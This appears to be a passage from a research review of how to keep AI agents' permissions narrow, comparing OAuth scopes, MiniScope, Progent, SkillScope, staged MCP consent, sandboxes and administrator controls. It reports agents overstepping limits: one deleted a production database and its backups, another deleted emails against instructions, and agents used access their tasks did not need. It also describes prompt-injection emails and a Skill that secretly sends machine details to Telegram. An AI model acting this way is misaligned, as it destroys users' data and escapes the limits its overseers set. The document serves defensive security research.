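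Nothing reliably shrinks the set of granted permissions, G, later on. Users forget what they have granted, and refusing a scope can break a task, as CloudSponge's empty address books showed. ChatGPT won't connect to Gmail unless the user accepts every permission it requests. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent products and found that they mostly relied on people to set limits. Each of three methods appeared in at least 14 of the products: written policies, approvals during a task, and settings for the scope of access. If users approve whatever they see, all three can fail together. The agent will then use some of the surplus permissions, if the *OVERACT* results carry over.

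This is a strong argument about general assistants, but it depends on the assistant getting all its access in one lasting grant and on users accepting everything. A developer could instead request each scope when a task first needs it, and Android users refused about one request in six. Most also chose narrower location access when they could see the option.

Some known grants still limit an agent even when the user approves everything. ChatGPT's Gmail permissions don't let it bypass the trash when deleting email, and an ordinary app can't change who may manage the mailbox even with full approval. The claim that scopes no longer limit an agent comes closest to being true for a coding agent that runs with its prompts turned off and no sandbox, where the user has stopped relying on scopes or approvals.

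### How much benefit has to disappear

The weak form requires only that scopes have lost more than half their benefit, so most of these objections don't refute it. Whether it holds for a particular grant depends on which harms the user fears. Suppose the agent can pass on what it reads, and the user divides 100 points among the harms it could do in the mailbox through access the invoice task doesn't need.

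| Harm | Points from a user who fears leaks | Points from a user who fears fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking private mail | 60 | 30 |
| Sending false mail in the user's name | 30 | 50 |
| Destroying mail | 10 | 20 |
| r with every scope approved | About 1 | About 1 |
| r with the read-only scope | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If an agent requests every scope and users approve them all, scopes give almost no protection against leaks or fraud. If it requests only read access, scopes still do little for a user who fears leaks, but they help one who fears fraud because the agent can read data without being able to change it. This benefit doesn't depend on users reading the permission prompt, because the developer chose what to request.

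The weak form therefore seems most plausible for general assistants and least plausible for single-purpose tools. The developer of a tool that only files invoices has no reason to request permission to send mail, and might lose users by doing so, while the developer of a general assistant usually has a reason to request every scope.

### Limits that hold when instructions fail

Defenders of scopes can accept most of this and still prefer an API, because a scope can block an action the model attempts, which instructions can't guarantee. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single API call, although its instructions prohibited destructive operations. It also cites an agent that deleted a researcher's emails despite explicit instructions not to. A token without permission to delete would have blocked either action.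 An API alone doesn't provide this protection, since the coding agent deleted the database through one.

Even a well-behaved model leaves a noticeable risk over many tasks. If the chance of overreach in one task is p, and tasks are independent, the chance of at least one in n tasks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent has a 1% chance of overreaching on each task, a user who delegates 200 tasks a year has an 87% chance of at least one overreach. At 0.1% per task, the chance is still 18%. Most of these incidents would be minor, but withholding a scope entirely prevents the actions it covers. Zhang, Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for advice on which emails to archive or delete, and an agent that removes some of them. With a read-only token, the agent could have given the same advice but could not have removed any emails.

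Scopes limit an agent only when it lacks some of them, so they don't limit an assistant that has been granted every one. But developers can request fewer scopes and administrators can restrict what staff may connect, and the provider's servers will enforce those decisions even for people who never read a consent screen. When an agent uses a person's ordinary logged-in session instead, the site has no list of the agent's permissions to check.

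*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a system that applies the same kind of permissions to API calls and web pages. Applications arrange their resources in a hierarchy, like folders in a file system. When an agent tries to access a resource, the system determines which permission the agent needs and checks whether the user has granted it. Michael and Roesner caution that these checks depend on functions supplied by outside tools, which may themselves use AI, so they don't consider the enforcement fully predictable.

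The advantage of APIs is therefore practical, because large services already define scopes and check them on every call, while few websites offer anything similar for browser agents. A second account can firmly limit a browser agent today, but only if the user is willing to set it up.

### Missing field data on agents' grants

Both forms of the claim are about what users typically grant, but no provider or agent developer appears to have published figures on the scopes users have granted to AI agents. The closest evidence is about other things. Balash and colleagues examined the grants on people's Google accounts, but in 2021 and mostly for ordinary apps. Anthropic's figures on allow-rules and bypass mode describe commands on a programmer's computer. Cloudflare has counted authorizations but hasn't reported which scopes they included.

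Agent developers disclose little about safety in general. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of prominent agents, found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries.

Providers probably have much of the necessary data. Google checks a token's scopes on every call, so it could report which scopes agents request, which ones users grant, and which ones the agents then use. Those figures still wouldn't show how much access agents need, since the agents in these experiments often used access their tasks didn't require.

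## What keeps access narrow when users do not read?

A user who accepts every request can still grant little access if something other than careful reading keeps the requests small. The limit could come from the user's own choice of a file, a program that works out what the task needs, a boundary around the agent, or a restriction set by an employer or provider. All of these can be tested by asking how much the agent could reach if its user said yes to everything.

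### Granting access by choosing a file

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed that operating systems infer permission from what the user does instead of asking a separate question. The camera, for example, would supply its own button for apps to place in their windows. When the user pressed it to take a picture, the press would also give the app access to the camera. Only a press by the user would count, so an app couldn't gain access by pressing the button itself.

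A file picker can keep access to documents narrow even when users don't read the permissions. With Google's per-file Drive scope, users choose a file as part of the task, so they don't have to understand what the scope allows. A careless user may still pick the wrong file, but that exposes less than carelessly approving an ordinary consent screen, which can give access to the whole drive.

Pickers work badly when the user wants the agent to find the right items, as with the invoices. Letting the user pick a whole folder doesn't always solve this. Developers report that choosing a folder in Google's picker can give an app access to the folder but not to the documents already in it, and one suggested workaround is to request full Drive access.

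### Calculating the smallest set of scopes

Software can also work out which scopes a task needs. In *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), the agent first submits a plan listing the operations it intends to perform. The system compares the plan with the service's public documentation, which lists the scopes that allow each operation. It then looks for the set of scopes that covers the plan and allows the fewest operations, counted scope by scope.

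Suppose a calendar service offers three scopes, and a user asks an agent what is on their work calendar this week. To answer, the agent has to see the calendar's name and list its events.

| Scope | What it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar details | See a calendar's name; see who shares it | 2 |
| Read events | See a calendar's name; list events; open an event | 3 |
| Full access | All four of these operations, plus creating, changing and deleting events, and changing who shares the calendar | 8 |

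An obvious method is to take the narrowest scope for each operation. That gives "Calendar details" for the name and "Read events" for the list, so the agent could also see who shares the calendar. MiniScope considers the operations together. Let d, e and f stand for the three scopes, each equal to 1 if the agent gets that scope and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is then to minimize

2d + 3e + 8f

subject to d + e + f ≥ 1, so that the agent can see the name, and e + f ≥ 1, so that it can list events. The answer is e = 1 and d = f = 0, which means "Read events" alone. Overlaps like this are common in practice. Google Calendar has 37 operations, and 24 of them have more than one route to authorization.

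MiniScope then asks the user whether to allow the scopes once, for the session or always, or to refuse them. It keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks every call before forwarding it, so an agent with permission to read events can't delete one. This added 1–6% to running time.

Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope's calculation with the scopes that language models chose from the same information, using invented requests for ten real applications. The commercial models matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time and the open models 20–34%. Models did much better in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, where they picked from a prepared list, and newer models may also do better without one. But there is little reason to use a model for a calculation that ordinary software can do exactly.

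The researchers also checked nine connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. Six requested more access than their advertised features needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting mail, although ChatGPT described the connector as read-only. A developer could have narrowed the request before any user saw a consent screen.

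### What the calculation leaves out

MiniScope measures a scope by the operations it allows, without considering the data it exposes. Google has one scope for reading public events and another for reading events on calendars the user owns. Both allow the same operations, so MiniScope treats them as equivalent, although leaking events from the user's own calendars would usually be much worse. MiniScope also can't divide a scope that the provider has made too broad, so for the invoice task it would still select permission to read the whole mailbox.

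Counting operations can also favor the more dangerous grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* describes two scopes, either of which would let an agent read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. One covers 286 operations and lets the agent change data, while the other covers 565 but is read-only. MiniScope would favor the first because it covers fewer operations. In 28.7% of such Google pairs, two reasonable measures of risk rank the scopes in opposite orders. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which won't help if that person doesn't read them.

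Choosing "Always allow" can undo much of the benefit of narrow permission requests. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and found that MiniScope interrupted users on 18% to 60% of them, depending on how the simulated user behaved. A user who always chose "Always allow" saw prompts only early on, until they had granted every permission their tasks required. MiniScope calculated a small addition each time, but the additions built up to the same broad access that a general assistant might have requested at the start. "Allow this session" prevents this but prompts users more often.

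A malicious email can also change the agent's plan. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to reply to a message that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. MiniScope correctly identifies that deletion needs more access and prompts the user to grant it, but a user who approves without reading would let the attack succeed.

### Rules about recipients, folders and amounts

Scopes can't limit an agent to last year's invoices, but software that checks each call can. In the system that Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present, a rule covers both a tool and the details the agent passes to it. For the invoice task, the rules might say:

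- Allow a mail search only if the search term is "invoice" and the dates fall in last year.
- Allow saving a file only if the destination is the chosen folder.
- Block everything else, including sending mail.

A language model writes these rules for a single task, whereas users wrote the rules in Yan's experiment. The model works from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. It can propose changes as the agent learns more. For example, if a to-do list from Alice includes sending a summary on Slack, the task now requires a tool for posting messages. Once the agent has looked up Alice's account name, the rules can restrict posting to Alice.

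When the model proposes a change to the rules, Progent uses ordinary software, rather than the model, to determine whether the change widens or narrows them. The software uses a solver, a program that can prove whether the new rules permit any tool call that the old ones didn't. Narrower rules take effect immediately, and wider ones need approval. If an email tricks the model into proposing a rule that lets the agent forward the inbox to a stranger, that rule still can't take effect without approval.

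Shi and colleagues assumed by default that users approve every change, so in their main test Progent accepted each wider rule automatically. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which attackers hide instructions in emails, web pages and other data. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without protection and 1.0% of the time with Progent. The rate was 2.5% with only the initial rules and no updates, and zero when a person reviewed the initial rules and every wider one. Nearly all the protection therefore came from the rules rather than from human review of them.

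Only 6% of proposed changes widened the rules, so a user would have few decisions to make. Agents also completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. An older defense lost more useful work because it could only block a tool completely or allow every use of it.

The main tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%, a smaller absolute reduction than with GPT-4o. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

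These results are better evidence about attacks than about excess access. The AgentDojo tests allowed all non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task, so the agent could still read more than it needed. They also didn't measure how often an agent overreached without an attacker. The checks run in software between the agent and its tools, so the service itself may still accept a stolen token that grants broader access.

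*Beyond OAuth* proposes a similar system called PAuth, which uses the wording of a task to determine which specific operations to permit. In the paper's tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. This is encouraging, but a perfect score also suggests that the tests weren't hard enough to find the system's limits. A vague request such as "sort out my inbox" gives any such system much less information about which operations to permit.

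### Checking add-ons before they run

An add-on can also extend an agent's access beyond the task. Agent Skills are bundles of written instructions and scripts that equip an agent for a particular job. One Skill draws a graph of the user's focused work but also includes instructions for the agent to send details of the computer to an outside Telegram account, and the user may see only the graph.

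*SkillScope* looks for such actions and restricts them. It first maps what the Skill's instructions and scripts can do, and marks actions that don't fit the Skill's stated purpose. It then generates user requests and runs the Skill with and without each marked action. An action counts as excessive for a request if the user didn't authorize it or if the task still works without it. Finally, SkillScope edits the Skill so that the action runs only when a request calls for it.

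Of 68,312 Skills from public marketplaces, 6,590 (nearly 10%) contained excessive actions. Edits to the Skills reduced the number of excessive actions that ran in later tests by 88.56%, and every legitimate task in those tests still worked. A marketplace can check for excessive actions before it publishes a Skill, so users don't have to do anything.

SkillScope changes the Skill but leaves the agent's own access as it was. It will also miss behavior that doesn't show up in the Skill's files or during testing, such as an attack through a flaw in other software that the Skill uses. The 10% is a share of published Skills. It doesn't show how often users encounter the problem, because a few popular Skills may account for most use.

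### Asking for more access later

An agent can start with a small grant and ask for more when a task requires it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends this for MCP servers that use OAuth. The July 2026 version works roughly as follows:

1. The agent's software contacts the server without a token. The server refuses, and names the scopes needed for the request, such as permission to read files.
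2. The software requests those scopes, and the user sees a consent screen.
3. Later, the agent tries to change a file. The server refuses again and names the missing scope.
4. The software requests a new token covering both the old scopes and the new one. If the user agrees, the agent tries again.

This depends on the server naming the right scopes in step 1. If it names none, the software should request every scope in the server's published list. The protocol's designers intend that list to contain only the scopes that basic features need, but the Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. If a server makes this mistake and names no scopes in step 1, the software will request everything at once instead of in stages. The guidance justifies this fallback by saying that general-purpose software lacks the information to choose scopes,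 so the provider and the user can decide at the consent screen, but users who don't read the screen will not decide well.

Scopes requested in stages also accumulate, because each new token normally includes the earlier ones, and dropping them could break other tasks. This accumulation limits the number of prompts. If an assistant might use 12 scopes and its grants never expire, it will make at most 12 requests that the user approves, but it may end up holding all 12 scopes. If grants instead expire after each session, and a session typically needs three scopes requested one at a time, a user with 20 sessions a month will see about 60 requests. Expiring grants keep access narrower but give the user many more occasions to approve a request without reading it.

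Servers can reduce the interruptions by requesting related scopes together, as the guidance recommends, but the agent then receives some access before needing it. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, points out that an agent's task may run for a long time and need more privileges as new information appears. A user who has left the agent working alone won't be there to answer the new requests.

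Some software has made it impractical to request permissions in stages. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that it offered no way to add a missing scope during a session, so they had to log out and go through consent again. This is one report about one version, but developers who expect such problems have good reason to request everything at the start.

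### Boundaries that replace prompts

A sandbox makes many of a coding agent's permission prompts unnecessary by limiting what any command can do. For example, it might let the agent write only in the project folder and connect only to a short list of websites. The agent can then run tests or delete old build files without asking, because a mistake can damage only what the sandbox lets the agent change.

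Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. Its staff may not be typical users, and the figure doesn't measure how much harm sandboxing prevented. Still, fewer prompts should help people pay attention to the ones that remain.

A sandbox can also make a broad allow-rule such as `python *` much less dangerous, because the operating system applies the same file and network limits to whatever code runs. Unlike automatic review, a sandbox doesn't need a model to judge whether the code is safe or whether the user wanted it.

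A sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. An agent that can read a password file and connect to any website can leak the password, even if it can't change any files. The same applies to MCP servers that run on the user's computer. MCP's security guidance recommends starting them in a sandbox with little access and letting users add specific folders or network connections.

Sandboxes give less protection when the valuable data has to be inside them. An agent that sorts a mailbox needs access to the mail, so blocking the agent from the rest of the computer won't stop it from deleting messages. A sandbox that is too restrictive also breaks tasks, which gives users a reason to loosen it or turn it off.

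### Reviews by providers

Providers can refuse a broad request before any user sees it. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers not to request broad Drive access if their features only upload, download or delete specific files or create folders. A developer who wants an exception has to show that the narrower scope would limit the app.

Google also makes broad access more expensive. According to a review email reposted in *Private message regarding*, apps that use its most sensitive scopes need a yearly security assessment by an outside company, while the per-file Drive scope needs no approval. In the earlier example, a developer with 1,000 users gained $100 by requesting an extra scope from everyone. An assessment costing more than $100 would remove that advantage. With a million users, the same developer would gain $100,000 and might readily pay for the assessment, so the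 fee probably deters small developers more than large ones.

Reviews can also obstruct legitimate uses. In *Google Drive builtin app verification*, a forum thread about the file-copying and synchronization program rclone, a participant said that Google's team did not consider the need to open existing files a sufficient reason for full Drive access. Per-file access is awkward for someone who wants to back up an entire drive. Reviewers also can't confirm that a particular task needs a scope when they evaluate a general assistant, only that the assistant's features do.

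Expiry limits access without requiring anyone to judge what the task needs. A thief has far less time to use a token that expires in an hour than a grant that lasts 180 days. But if renewal happens on a consent screen, users who accept everything will restore the grant each time. Automatically withdrawing unused access, as Android does for apps, works better for these users because they don't have to respond to a prompt.

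### Do administrators do better?

Administrators have good reasons to be more careful than individual users. By Herley's reasoning, reading is worth the effort only if the effort is smaller than the harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose an administrator spends an hour examining an app that 1,000 employees want. That is 3.6 seconds per employee, less than the ten seconds each might need to read the consent screen. The administrator is also more likely to understand the screen, and can protect all 1,000 employees by refusing the app once.

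The evidence on what administrators grant is less encouraging. Technical staff largely control the cloud accounts and GitHub workflows described at the start, and both had far more access than they used or needed. The cloud figure comes from a vendor and measures use, not need, but accounting for permissions needed only occasionally may not change the result much. For example, a backup job with 100 permissions might use one in a typical month and need four others to restore data after a failure, which would still leave 95 it doesn't need.

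AI agents may be following the same pattern. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* says companies typically give an agent fixed credentials for every tool its role might require. It proposes limiting each role's access, narrowing that access further for each task, and banning dangerous combinations of tools. Banning such combinations could stop an agent from leaking mail through a shared Drive file.

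*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat. But only about a quarter listed defining what an agent may do among their two main controls for AI, fewer than chose any other control. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, only 49% said they could audit every action an agent takes.

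This appears to be a vendor survey. The article quotes an executive at Illumio, which sells software for containing intrusions, and vendors benefit when customers believe their own controls are weak. The results are also self-reported rather than drawn from actual permission settings. The executive says companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes". This is plausible because removing a permission may immediately break a process and prompt complaints from colleagues, while unused access usually prompts none.

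Administrators can help keep access narrow by limiting which apps and accounts people can use, but they also grant too much access when they set up permissions themselves. OWASP's *MCP02:2025* (2025), security guidance for MCP, recommends temporary access and regular checks for permissions that have grown beyond what an agent needs. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, advises companies to limit each agent to the tools its tasks require rather than rely on the agent's judgment. Neither source includes data on how many companies follow its advice.

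### Comparing the approaches

No experiment has tested these approaches on the same tasks, so comparing them is partly a matter of judgment. The percentages for attention also measure different things. MiniScope's is a share of user requests, Progent's is a share of proposed rule changes, and Anthropic's is a reduction in prompts.

| Approach | Access if the user accepts everything | Why a legitimate task might fail | Demand on the user's attention |
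|---|---|---|---|
| File picker | The chosen files, which build up over time | The user didn't choose a necessary file | A choice for each file or group of files |
| MiniScope | Every scope the agent's plans have required | The plan left out an operation and the user is away | Prompts on 18–60% of simulated requests |
| Progent | What the model's rules allow for the task | The rules are too strict | Approval for 6% of rule changes |
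| SkillScope | The agent's existing access, with fewer excessive actions by Skills | An edit removes something useful | None if a marketplace does the checking |
| Staged MCP requests | Every scope that tasks have required so far | The software can't request a missing scope | A consent screen for each new scope or group |
| Sandbox | Everything inside the boundary | The task needs something outside it | 84% fewer prompts in Anthropic's own use |
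| Employer or provider limits | Whatever the limit permits | A reviewer rejects a real need | Little for users, more for administrators |

For a general assistant whose user never reads permission prompts, approaches that reset permissions for each task are the most promising. MiniScope and staged requests start with narrow access, but the total grows unless permissions expire. Progent's rules avoid this problem, though they depend on a model interpreting the request correctly. File pickers are simpler and more reliable when the user already knows which files the agent needs.

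Another obstacle is that some of the best results come from systems that most people can't yet choose in the products they use. Michael and Roesner found that none of the 21 proposed systems they reviewed combined low user effort, formally defined rules and enforcement that doesn't rely on AI. The five commercial agents they tested achieved few of these aims.

### Agents in a logged-in browser

Few of these methods transfer easily to a browser agent. A file picker protects the user only if the agent can't operate it. An agent that clicks and types in the user's browser might choose the files itself, and the website would have trouble telling its clicks from the user's. The browser or operating system would have to keep the picker out of the agent's control, as Roesner and colleagues required for their buttons.

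MiniScope needs a list of operations and the permissions that cover them, which most websites don't publish. Zhu and colleagues think their method could extend to browser agents if someone defined suitable permissions. Progent works with named tools and their inputs, while a browser agent may click at a point on the screen. Shi and colleagues suggest future rules could restrict clicks to certain regions, but a button in the same place can do different things on different pages.

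Staged OAuth requests and provider reviews don't limit an agent that uses a person's existing session. An employer can still restrict which sites the agent may open or give it a separate account with less data. Another option is a sandbox such as Cellmate, which Michael and Roesner's review includes. Cellmate predicts a policy for a browser agent from the context and enforces it without AI. It could limit the agent even if the website offers no scopes, but the predicted policy has to match what the user wants.
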